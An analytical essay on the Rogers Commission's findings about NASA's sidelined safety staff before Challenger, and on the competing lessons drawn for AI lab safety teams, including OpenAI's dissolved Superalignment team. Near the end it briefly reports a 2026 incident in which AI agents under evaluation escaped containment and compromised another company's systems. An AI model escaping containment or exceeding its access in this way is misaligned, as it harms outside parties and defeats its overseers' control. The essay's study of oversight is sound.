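# The Rogers Commission's "Silent Safety Program" and the sidelining of safety teams at AI labs

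## What the Rogers Commission found about NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, a presidential commission led by former secretary of state William P. Rogers, investigated the accident and published its report that June. Chapter VII, *The Silent Safety Program* (1986), is about NASA's safety staff, meaning the people in its safety, reliability and quality assurance offices rather than the engineers who designed the hardware. The commissioners found it odd that no witness had mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony.

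Writers now cite Challenger in arguments about safety teams at AI companies, the groups that research, test or review the safety of a company's models. Some use it to argue that these teams need authority and independence from the managers whose work they check, with a separate reporting line, budget and access to senior leadership. At least one has used it to argue that having a separate safety team is itself a mistake. Both arguments depend on what went wrong at NASA.

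### The joint, the three levels and the teleconference

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints", the second as a backup to the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning propellant. The backup was doubtful. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the second ring could lose contact with the metal. On Challenger a field joint in the right-hand booster leaked hot gas, and the shuttle's fuel tank ruptured. (Each booster also had a joint at the nozzle, with O-rings of its own. It played no part in the accident, but much of the damage on earlier flights happened there.)

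NASA managed the shuttle on three levels. Level I was Headquarters in Washington. Level II was the program office at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Level III consisted of the project offices at individual centers, including the booster project office at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, built the booster motors and answered to Marshall.

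On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would drop into the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Cold O-rings are stiffer and seal more slowly, and the worst leak of soot past a field-joint ring had come on the coldest launch to date, when the rings were at 53 degrees. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986), the Rogers Commission's chapter on the launch decision, reconstructs the evening from testimony. In a teleconference with Marshall, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the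 break, Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launch. Mulloy considered the objection a Level III matter that had been settled at that level, so neither Arnold Aldrich at Level II nor Jesse Moore at Level I heard about it before liftoff.

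Thirty-four people took part in that call, 16 on the Marshall side and 18 from Thiokol. The Rogers Commission printed their names and job titles, and none of the titles mentions safety, reliability or quality. Nobody had thought to invite anyone from those offices. The safety staff also had no representative on the Mission Management Team, which took over responsibility for a shuttle's readiness 48 hours before launch.

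The people who tried to stop the launch were engineers at Thiokol, not NASA's safety staff. Chief among them were Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who worked on the joint and kept arguing after their managers had begun to change their position. The early warnings inside NASA also came from rocket engineers. According to *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), the Rogers Commission's chapter on the joint's past, Leon Ray and John Miller, two engineers at Marshall, objected to the design in writing between 1977 and 1979. It is therefore a mistake to describe Challenger as a case of managers overruling their safety team, because the managers overruled engineers and the safety staff were not there.

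### Staffing and reporting lines

On paper, NASA's Chief Engineer at Headquarters had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance, with a staff of 20. The Rogers Commission found that one staff member spent 25 percent of their time on this work for the shuttle and another spent 10 percent. Together, their work on the shuttle, which had flown nine times in 1985, amounted to about a third of one full-time job.

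The centers had many more people and different problems. Johnson's safety staff, who supported Level II, lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware, so they were poorly equipped to question anything about the boosters. Kennedy Space Center, the launch site, had many safety offices, most of which reported to the supervisors in charge of preparing shuttles for flight. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware.

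Marshall's arrangement matters most here because Marshall was responsible for the joint. Its safety staff had to confirm that delivered hardware met its specifications, which an office can probably do from inside an engineering directorate. They also had to act as what the Rogers Commission called a "watch dog" over engineering judgment, which meant being willing to tell their own boss's people that they were wrong. Hardy, who was appalled on the teleconference, was that boss's deputy. The commissioners thought a working watchdog could have prevented the accident, and they blamed both the reporting line and the shortage of people.

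### What stopped reaching Levels I and II

Until March 1983, Level III had to report to Level II every problem and trend involving flight-critical hardware, and how it had closed out each problem. NASA then limited the requirement to problems with common hardware items or the physical interfaces between elements. As a result, Level II lost track of safety problems that arose within a single project, including the one with the booster joint.

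Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, proposed the change that left safety staff without this information, and Level II approved it. Raines explained in a memo after the accident that he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements weren't productive once the shuttle was operational. The Rogers Commission found his decision hard to understand even in retrospect, and Level II's approval harder still. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly problem reports to a long list of people, but the only one at Johnson was an engineer in the flight control division, and the list included nobody from Johnson's safety directorate.

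NASA had a separate channel for in-flight anomalies, but its reporting rules were scattered across many documents, and people disagreed about which ones applied. Aldrich testified that the booster project hadn't classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its submissions to Level II, so his office had nothing to track from one flight to the next.

The worst omission concerned a launch constraint, NASA's term for a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. When Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April 1985 flight, it found that hot gas had eroded the primary O-ring by 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070. The primary ring had never sealed, and the secondary had eroded too. Mulloy put a constraint on all later flights and then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, but Marshall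 told neither Level II nor Level I.

By January 1986 the constraint had dropped out of the review process. Brian Russell of Thiokol testified to the Rogers Commission that Marshall had asked the company in December to close out old problems, and that he understood the request to come from James Kingsbury, the director of science and engineering, to whom Marshall's quality office reported. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem, although it had no fix yet. On January 23, five days before the launch, the people running Marshall's problem-tracking system logged the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that he had meant to keep it open. It may have been only a mistake, since Kingsbury himself had demanded priority for the O-rings in September. But the quality representative at the readiness reviews used that system to remind managers of open problems, and this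 time gave no reminder.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (October 1986) also faults NASA's safety program for never critiquing the engineering analysis managers used to explain the O-ring damage, and for giving senior managers no independent view at the readiness reviews.

Problem reports also gave the field joint an outdated rating. NASA rated parts by what their failure would do. Criticality 1 meant that failure would lead to the loss of the crew or the vehicle and that the part had no working backup; 1R meant the same stakes with a backup. NASA moved the field joint from 1R to 1 in December 1982, having accepted that the second O-ring might not hold. Most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall still carried the 1R label afterwards, and so did Marshall's tracking system on March 7, 1986, more than five weeks after the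 accident. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, called this "a sheer quality escape", NASA's phrase for failing to catch an avoidable problem. A manager who relied on those reports would have believed in a backup that NASA no longer counted on. Even the Chief Engineer, Milton Silveira, was unaware of the problem in 1982. He told the Rogers Commission that he would have insisted on a design change had he known then that the seal lacked a backup.

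*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of a history of the Marshall center, argues that the commissioners oversimplified, because Marshall's managers had studied the joint, judged it safe and told their superiors so. That fits with a briefing at Headquarters in August 1985, which covered every earlier case of O-ring erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. This is a fair defense of the managers' honesty but a weak defense of the safety staff, whose job included testing such conclusions.

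### The missed trend

Spotting trends is routine work for a reliability office. The Rogers Commission pointed out that field-joint O-ring problems occurred on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth through the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Nobody had put these figures together. Bunn told the commissioners that "the data just jumps off the page at you" once someone did.

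The figure "more than half" is wrong for field joints alone. The Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight table, one chapter earlier, shows field-joint damage on six of the fifteen flights from the tenth to the twenty-fourth, or seven of sixteen counting Challenger. The figure is right only if nozzle joints are included, which brings the count to twelve of fifteen. Damage still became more common under either count. Flights with field-joint damage rose from one of the first nine to six of the next fifteen, and flights with damage to either kind of joint rose from two to twelve.

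A likely cause was one of NASA's own safety checks. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to see whether they leaked. From the tenth flight on they used 200 pounds per square inch on the field joints, where they had earlier used 50 and then 100. The higher pressure could blow holes through the putty, and at ignition each hole gave hot gas a path to the ring. On the nozzle joints the commissioners could follow the effect in steps: problems on 12 percent of flights with the check at 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100, and 88 percent at 200. (Other things had changed too, including the type of putty and the contractor that assembled the boosters, and a combination may have been at work.)

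Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew about the blow holes, but at a readiness review in July 1985, Moore, at Level I, was told that raising the pressure on the nozzle joints would reduce or eliminate the erosion. Technicians had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded.

On the same flights, joint damage was more common in the cold. All four launches with joints at 63 degrees or below had damage in a field joint, compared with three of the twenty launches at 66 or above. Challenger's joint temperature was 31 degrees. On the night of the teleconference, managers compared the temperatures of only the damaged flights, and those look evenly spread, so the pattern did not show.

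### Cuts after the shuttle became "operational"

NASA declared the shuttle operational in late 1982, after four test flights. Marshall's safety offices then lost more people than they replaced, and Headquarters reorganized and transferred staff several times. According to the Rogers Commission, the apparent reason was a belief that routine flights would need less checking.

That was backwards for a vehicle with so little history. More launches meant more hardware to prepare and more anomalies to investigate, with less time before the next flight. The mission before Challenger's had returned with a serious brake failure and more O-ring erosion. Challenger launched sixteen days after that mission's launch, and nobody had evaluated either problem as part of the review for Challenger's flight.

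The size of the cuts is harder to establish. The commission's chapter gives no headcounts for them, and the House Committee on Science and Technology wrote only that a disproportionate reduction "may have occurred" in the safety staff at Headquarters and Marshall. The committee did reject the "operational" label behind the cuts, saying the shuttle was not operational in the sense that airlines or the military use the word.

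The Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel lapsed in the same period. NASA had created it in 1974 to identify hazards to crews and advise program managers about them. It had fourteen members, ten of them from Johnson, and it met 24 times through 1978, which got engineers, project managers and astronauts talking about safety. But NASA had expected to need it only during design, development and flight testing, and it had effectively stopped working by 1980. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with a subpanel that took on neither its members nor its functions. The Rogers Commission judged that the shuttle program had no focal point for flight safety after that. A senior advisory body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, continued to operate, but it covered the whole program, and the commissioners found no sign that it had looked into the details of the booster joint.

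### The six findings

The chapter ends with six findings. The safety staff's absence from the launch decision, with which it opens, is not among them. In plain words, the Rogers Commission found that:

1. NASA had cut the safety staff at Marshall and Headquarters enough to seriously limit what they could do.
2. At Kennedy and Marshall, safety offices reported to the very organizations whose work they had to check.
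3. The rules for reporting problems were unclear, and critical information failed to reach the right managers.
4. Little or no analysis of trends in the O-ring damage took place.
5. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights grew, which made missions less safe.
6. Five weeks after the accident, Marshall's problem-reporting system still gave the wrong criticality for the field joint.

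## Two opposite lessons drawn for AI labs

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's two leaders had just left, one of them complaining publicly that the company neglected safety. Some people concluded that safety teams need protection from management. Others, including the policy writer Dean Ball, thought OpenAI had made a sensible change, and Ball cited Challenger in support.

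### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) had announced the team the previous July. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), would lead it. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI also pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. It formally pledged this to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute, but people familiar with the team's work understood it as a promise to the team.

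The team got far less. Half a dozen of those people spoke anonymously to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* and said that executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant 5 percent a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said it had been bad from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

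Leike also gave broader reasons for leaving. In posts covered in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he said that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities and that much more of its effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models. His complaint was about resources and priorities, whereas Thiokol's engineers had warned about one launch.

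OpenAI described the change as a reorganization. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams weeks earlier. It reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Later that month, Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on all its projects. The committee therefore had direct access to the chief executive but wasn't independent of him.

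Axios noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety teams. All these companies argued for integration, which means doing safety work throughout the company, inside the engineering and product teams, rather than in a separate group. Critics answered that only a dedicated team could secure resources and a place in management decisions.

### The case for independence

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on Challenger to argue in detail for independence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger launch. It means gradually accepting a known fault as normal because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch believed it was safe.

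Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms and find all four at AI companies.

Production pressure shifts the burden of proof. People who want to delay a launch must show that it's unsafe, when the people who want to go ahead should have to show that it's safe. Competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, puts the same pressure on releases. Past success also gives false assurance. Each shuttle that came home with eroded O-rings made the next approval easier, and each AI model that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of its successor.

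"Structural secrecy", another of Vaughan's terms, is the way hierarchy and the division of labor keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA's Level II lost track of the booster joint in this way. At AI companies, Barkett and colleagues argue, safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information, and testers can document a dangerous finding without the power to act on it. The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw, and AI companies now write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

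The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anyone can check that AI companies write their own policies, because the companies publish them. The evidence for structural secrecy consists largely of public statements by researchers who resigned, and Leike's statement doesn't fit that claim very well, because OpenAI's leaders had heard his views and disagreed with him.

Barkett and colleagues say NASA's safety engineers reported to the same management chain that was under pressure to launch. They want AI companies to put safety organizations outside the management chain responsible for releases and let them delay or halt a release. The managers trying to ship it could not override that decision. The safety organizations would also report their findings outside the company. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and a release could move to its next stage only with positive evidence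 of safety.

The claim about reporting lines is right for Marshall and Kennedy. But if people throughout the booster program had come to see eroded O-rings as normal, a separate office with a veto would have helped only if its own staff saw them differently.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They list "safety review lacks veto power" among the signs of bad incentives in AI development, and pair it with the 737 MAX rather than Challenger. They use Challenger to discuss dissent, because Thiokol's engineers were free to object, did so repeatedly and were overruled. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need protected channels, standing and a real capacity to affect the decision, as well as permission to object. A company that appoints an official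 critic without these may get only the appearance of scrutiny.

They also describe a working version of such authority in the "site reliability" engineers who keep large technology companies' online services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and if it exceeds that limit, new features are delayed. Leaders can often still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately made difficult and requires a formal review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues point out that a company has its own business reasons to avoid downtime. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think the commitment has to come from outside, such as from regulation. They accept integration too, since the reliable organizations they admire spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision.

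Other writers on this side use the space program more loosely. A 2026 forum essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, contrasts Challenger with the 1967 launchpad fire that killed three Apollo astronauts, after which NASA halted the program for twenty months. The essay accuses the AI company Anthropic of normalizing deviance. Its main example is that Anthropic, under time pressure, used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software evaluating that same model. It proposes an independent body, "analogous to a flight director", with the authority to halt progress. The analogy is odd because Apollo's flight directors ran the missions, which makes them a better example of operational staff with the power to stop than of a separate safety office.

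Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like Apollo or the Titanic. He resigned because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI". He admired the redundancy that brought the Apollo 13 crew home, but his comparison doesn't include Challenger.

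### Ball's case for integration

Ball published *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* in Hyperdimensional, his newsletter on AI policy, within days of the dissolution. He suspected that OpenAI was "making a healthy move". He claimed more generally that organizations doing high-stakes engineering are usually safer if they don't rely solely on a separate safety team.

Ball argues that a separate team acts as a kind of internal regulator, which breeds an "us vs. them" relationship with everyone else. Engineers and managers then stop cooperating with it and may dismiss even its legitimate warnings. They may also treat safety as a formality, since it's officially somebody else's job. He says both things happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster and again before the Columbia disaster in 2003.

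The safety team can also lose sight of the whole system. It is separate from much of the work and has too much to watch, so it drifts toward checking compliance. Ball's examples are the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, where he says safety teams focused on regulations and employees' conduct and missed larger dangers. He adds that all these accidents had complex causes. His AI example is Google's Gemini model, which he thinks Google turned into a political caricature in the name of safety and ethics. He gives no evidence that a separate team was responsible.

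Ball quotes Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has warned that safety bureaucracies turn an ethical duty of the people doing the work into paperwork for people who don't do it. On the other side, Barkett and colleagues also cite Dekker, for his account of how organizations drift toward failure under competitive pressure.

Some of Ball's argument is specific to AI. He observes that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team because making AI smarter is the whole company's job, and he thinks safety should be everyone's job too. Safety research is also hard to separate from other AI research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as an alignment technique, and it later became the key to making ChatGPT a useful product. Ball also considers alignment partly a political problem, which no single team could solve,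 because people disagree about what AI should do.

Ball still writes that "some centralized safety oversight is essential", and he later told a reader that he certainly wasn't against having safety personnel on staff. But he doesn't say what powers the central overseers should have, which is the question Barkett and colleagues most want to settle. If Ball's overseers could stop a release, the two sides would be fairly close.

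Ball has since joined OpenAI. He announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, from June 2026, that he would start on July 6 as head of Strategic Futures, a new team reporting to the chief strategy officer. He had earlier been a senior policy adviser at the White House, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). The job came two years after the essay, so it can't explain what he wrote, and he says nobody at OpenAI will approve his writing in advance. Still, his team works on both public policy and internal governance for the company whose reorganization he defended.

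### Who warned about the O-rings

The Rogers Commission found that safety staff were absent and that the warnings about the O-rings came from engineers, chiefly at Thiokol. Ball writes that investigators found "safety-focused teams" had raised the problem and that others ignored them, and this mistake matters to his argument.

Perhaps Ball meant those engineers, but they weren't a separate safety team, so their treatment is no evidence against having one. They were much closer to what he recommends: people inside the engineering organization who took responsibility for safety, knew the hardware and took part in the teleconference. Their managers overruled them anyway, which is evidence that integrating safety into engineering has limits.

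The commissioners also drew the opposite conclusion about organization. They recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of its programs, with a head who would report directly to the Administrator, and NASA did so.

Other parts of the Challenger record fit Ball's argument better. The safety staff at Johnson knew too little about the boosters to question anything, which is the remoteness he worries about. Marshall also closed the O-ring problem in its tracking system while it was still unsolved, a clear case of box-ticking. These examples show how a separate safety office can exist and do little good, but not that NASA would have been safer without one.

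Writers who want safety experts to have more authority have made the same mistake. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that people should take warnings of disaster seriously even when the disaster seems unlikely, and that hospital managers shouldn't be able to override their consultants on critical care. He presents the story of Roger Boisjoly and the other Thiokol engineers as a lesson in "how not to listen to one's safety team", although he correctly says elsewhere in the piece that they had designed the system they were warning about.

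### Research group or watchdog

Readers of Hyperdimensional challenged Ball on other grounds. One objected that Superalignment was a research project, never a watchdog, and that OpenAI's separate "trust and safety" team came closer to the internal regulator Ball described. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of Superalignment supports this objection. It presented Superalignment's research as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models and gave the team no role in approving releases.

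Ball called this a fair point but stood by his analysis. He replied that trust and safety teams mostly deal with how people use a product after release. He also thought the Superalignment team had seen the whole company as accountable to it, and he cited a podcast interview with Leike. In his view, Anthropic did better because it treated safety as the whole company's job. The original reader had also cited Anthropic, because it has a separate team for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another reader noted that both descriptions can be true, since a company can make safety everyone's job and still keep a dedicated research team. That reader added that the company can replace the team's people if the team works badly.

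The objection weakens Ball's use of NASA, but it also weakens the episode as an example for the other side. The team was a research group with no say over releases, so its case can't show whether a safety team with a veto would work. The episode does illustrate a safety team's dependence on management for resources. Although the team had a public pledge and was led by a cofounder, it still had to ask executives for chips.

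Another reader pointed out that if people ignore a safety team and disaster follows, that doesn't show they would be safer without one. Ball replied that he wanted safety built into every part of AI development. The reader doubted that OpenAI was doing this and thought the company was closing the team because the team's leaders had quit in protest. OpenAI said the change had begun weeks earlier, which counts against that explanation, but there is only the company's word for this.

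Ball gave little weight to claims from people who had just lost an internal power struggle. He asked instead for "a single example, anywhere on earth" of a model behaving as people worried about extinction predict. An incident in July 2026 comes close to being one. According to OpenAI's own report, which Barkett and colleagues cite, AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's production systems. The incident makes the risk harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether a separate team would manage that risk better.

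### Where the Challenger material comes from

None of these writers relies on Chapter VII, and no text on AI appears to quote its title. Ball refers to the accident investigations in general. Barkett and colleagues cite Vaughan on NASA's reporting lines and the Rogers Commission's report only for the accident itself. Kroll and colleagues use Vaughan and a memoir by Allan McDonald, who worked at Thiokol. The forum essay on Apollo names the Rogers Commission but, like Price, draws on the report's appendix by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman contrasted NASA managers' estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle, 1 in 100,000, with the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100.

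Most of this writing therefore describes Challenger as a case in which engineers gave a warning and managers overruled it. That account is true, and it's a good reason to give dissenters more power. Chapter VII describes a different failure, in which the safety staff were in no position to give a warning, so a veto would have been little use to them.

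## Whether a stronger safety office would have stopped the launch

The Rogers Commission believed that a better safety office could have prevented the accident, but it wrote only that such an office "could have taken action" and that the accident "might have been avoided". Its argument began with testimony from Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, who described five failures of communication or organization behind the launch decision. The commissioners blamed the safety program for four of them: missing rules for reporting problems, weak analysis of trends, wrong criticality ratings, and the absence of safety staff from important discussions.

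Better reporting would have helped only if someone had recognized the danger in the reports. The claim that a stronger safety office would have stopped the launch therefore depends mostly on the trends, the ratings and the discussions, and the evidence for these is uneven.

### The chart nobody drew

Trend analysis is the easiest part to defend. After the accident, two investigators working for the commission, neither of them an engineer, charted temperature against booster damage for every launch. They found the link that Thiokol's engineers had been unable to demonstrate the night before the launch. Vaughan thinks this chart would have stopped the launch, because NASA's engineering culture trusted numbers over intuition (*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a 1998 summary of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*). *The Challenger Accident* adds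 that the forecast temperature of 29 degrees was 3.6 standard deviations below the average for earlier launches.

So the analysis required the flight records, some time and a reason to look, but no special knowledge of rockets. A working reliability office would generally have had all three. But it would have needed to do the analysis before the teleconference, because a safety officer who only joined the call would have seen the same charts as everyone else. Thiokol's engineers were so rushed that evening that they divided up the charts and faxed them without reviewing them together, and Marshall's managers found errors that undercut the argument.

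An earlier chance came in February 1985, after the launch at 53 degrees, when Thiokol told Marshall's booster review board that cold could slow the sealing of the joint and make erosion more likely. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the presentation to the next board up barely mentioned temperature. The board above that got one sentence on the joint damage, and Level I heard nothing about temperature. A safety officer who attended all these reviews could have asked why the warning had been dropped. But Thiokol's engineers had themselves concluded that the joints were acceptable. They attributed the cold to very rare weather and didn't ask for a temperature limit, so the safety officer would have had to be more worried than they were.

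### Would the right rating have mattered?

The commissioners wrote that the outdated 1R label on the field joint made informed decisions impossible. This is probably too strong, because the correct rating didn't change the minds of managers who knew about it. Glynn Lunney ran Level II when it approved the change to Criticality 1, and he maintained afterwards that "there was redundancy". Marshall's managers thought the new rating covered a rare worst case, such as a badly assembled joint. They believed that in nearly all circumstances the second O-ring would seal if the first one didn't.

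Correctly labeling every form would have given these managers information they had already read and discounted. A correct label might have mattered more to someone outside the booster project who took it at face value. The Chief Engineer, for example, said he would have insisted on a new design.

### A safety official in the room

Inviting safety staff to the teleconference might not have stopped the launch, though the commissioners' surprise that nobody did suggests it would have helped. A safety official had attended a longer and calmer meeting about the same problem five months earlier, and the launch still went ahead.

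Henry Quong, who directed reliability, maintainability and quality assurance in the Chief Engineer's office, attended the August 1985 briefing at Headquarters. Thiokol wrote in its briefing documents that O-ring damage had become more frequent since NASA introduced a new putty, higher leak-check pressures and more powerful motors. It then listed a leak check at the higher pressure of 200 pounds per square inch as one of its conditions for continuing to fly safely. Neither Quong nor anyone else at the meeting recommended grounding the shuttle.

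The House Committee on Science and Technology used this briefing to dispute the Rogers Commission's emphasis on poor communication. It agreed that NASA's safety programs were "grossly inadequate", but thought the fundamental problem was several years of bad technical decisions by senior people who had the information they needed. The briefing also weakens the commissioners' argument about trends, because a safety official had been shown at least an outline of the trend.

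In Quong's defense, the briefing left out important test results. That June, Thiokol had tested how quickly an O-ring regained contact with the metal when the joint opened. At 100 degrees the ring never lost contact, and at 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperatures making the sealing problem worse. An official who had his own engineers or routinely received Thiokol's test reports might have known to ask about what was missing.

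Marshall's safety staff had a more direct chance to intervene. NASA's rules required the quality organization, along with project management and engineering, to approve each waiver of the O-ring launch constraint. If Marshall followed those rules, its quality office approved six waivers in a row. The office was not independent of the engineers, though it had a formal right to object.

A better argument for having a safety officer on the teleconference is that two engineers' objections were never raised on it. Ben Powers, a motor engineer at Marshall, told his boss that he supported Thiokol "100 percent" and thought it was too cold to launch. Keith Coates, a former chief engineer for the motor, had also raised concerns that day. Powers later explained that "you don't override your chain of command". A safety officer from outside that chain could have spoken for him without knowing anything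 about rubber. Marshall's own quality staff were poorly placed to do this because they worked under Hardy's boss.

### If senior managers had known

It is unclear whether word from such an officer would have stopped the launch. The Rogers Commission, in its chapter on the launch decision, thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology criticized Marshall for not telling the decision-makers about the teleconference, but found no evidence that telling them would have made a difference.

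These judgments conflict less than they seem to. The commissioners used "all of the facts" to mean the recent history of the joint, the written recommendation against launching, the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers gave way, and a separate concern about ice on the launch pad. If Marshall had sent a short report, Aldrich would probably have learned only that Thiokol had been concerned about the cold and now recommended launching, which would have reassured him. The full account might have led him to stop the launch, but someone would have had to collect the facts first.

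Jesse Moore, at Level I, had received only an oral summary of the August briefing. He testified to the House committee that if he had also read the document, he would have formed a team of experts to study the joint and recommend what to do. That would have been useful, but well short of grounding the shuttle.

### Why the safety staff had no evidence of their own

Vaughan's *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990) argues that NASA's safety regulators missed flaws in management and design whose correction might have prevented the accident. Vaughan agrees with the commissioners on this but explains it differently. She thinks the safety staff's ignorance came mainly from how the whole agency handled information.

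The engineers and managers assigned to the booster ran the tests and did the calculations, and everyone else, including the safety staff, depended on their work. The shuttle had some 60 million parts, so reviewers relied heavily on oral briefings and, as Vaughan puts it, could challenge only what was presented to them. The booster group kept defending the joint with data. Safety officials eventually accepted it too because they had nothing with which to dispute the group's numbers, not necessarily because they were timid or lazy.

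Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later comparison of the two shuttle accidents, adds that the safety staff depended on NASA for money and authority. The staff lost people and skills as NASA moved work to contractors, and it couldn't run its own tests. The House committee also found in 1986 that NASA had reduced or closed some of its in-house facilities for safety research. NASA's outside safety panel had more independence, but it inspected too rarely to compensate.

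On this account, adding one more person to the teleconference would have changed little unless that person brought separate evidence. After the Columbia accident, Newswise's *Space Shuttle NASA Expert, Author of Challenger Disaster Book* reported a stronger claim from Vaughan, that NASA's structure made the decision to launch Challenger "an inevitable mistake". This is hard to reconcile with her belief that a simple chart would have stopped the launch. The two views are consistent only if "inevitable" means that NASA, as it was organized, would never have produced the chart.

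She also maintains that Marshall's managers broke no rules. If so, a safety office that only checked compliance would have found nothing wrong. But she seems to be mistaken about the launch constraint that Marshall failed to report. A fairly ordinary compliance check could have caught the omission, and Level II would then have known about the worst O-ring damage so far.

### What NASA changed after 1986

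The Rogers Commission recommended a Headquarters safety office that would report directly to the Administrator. According to Vaughan, the office was to have independent funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. The commission also wanted a shuttle safety panel that would report to the program manager.

The House Committee on Science and Technology supported the new office but complained that its duties were unclear. It wanted the office's head to have the authority to stop a flight, or even the whole process of planning missions. It asked for an independent assessment of the redesigned joint, and it wanted the office to help set and judge contractors' fees. (Under the contract for preparing shuttles at Kennedy, a fee based largely on keeping costs down could reach 14 percent of the contract's value, while the award that took in the contractor's safety record could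 reach only 1 percent.)

NASA created the office, which it later renamed Safety and Mission Assurance, but did not give it direct authority. Each center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. This was still an improvement at Marshall, where safety staff had reported to the head of engineering. Funding was a worse problem, because the activities that the centers' safety offices oversaw also paid for those offices. A manager under pressure to save money or time was therefore paying for the people who might slow the work down.

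NASA carried out more of the other reforms. It reviewed its list of critical parts and fixed some of them, began recording all anomalies, and set up systems to analyze trends. Engineers who had attended only the lower-level readiness reviews could now take part in all of them. By the time of the next accident, NASA had adopted much of what the commissioners thought a good safety program should do, but it had not given the program the independence they thought it needed.

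### Columbia

Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, on its way back to Florida, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had been coming off for years, and people throughout NASA knew about it. A few days after the accident, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, held up a piece of foam about the same size and discounted it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

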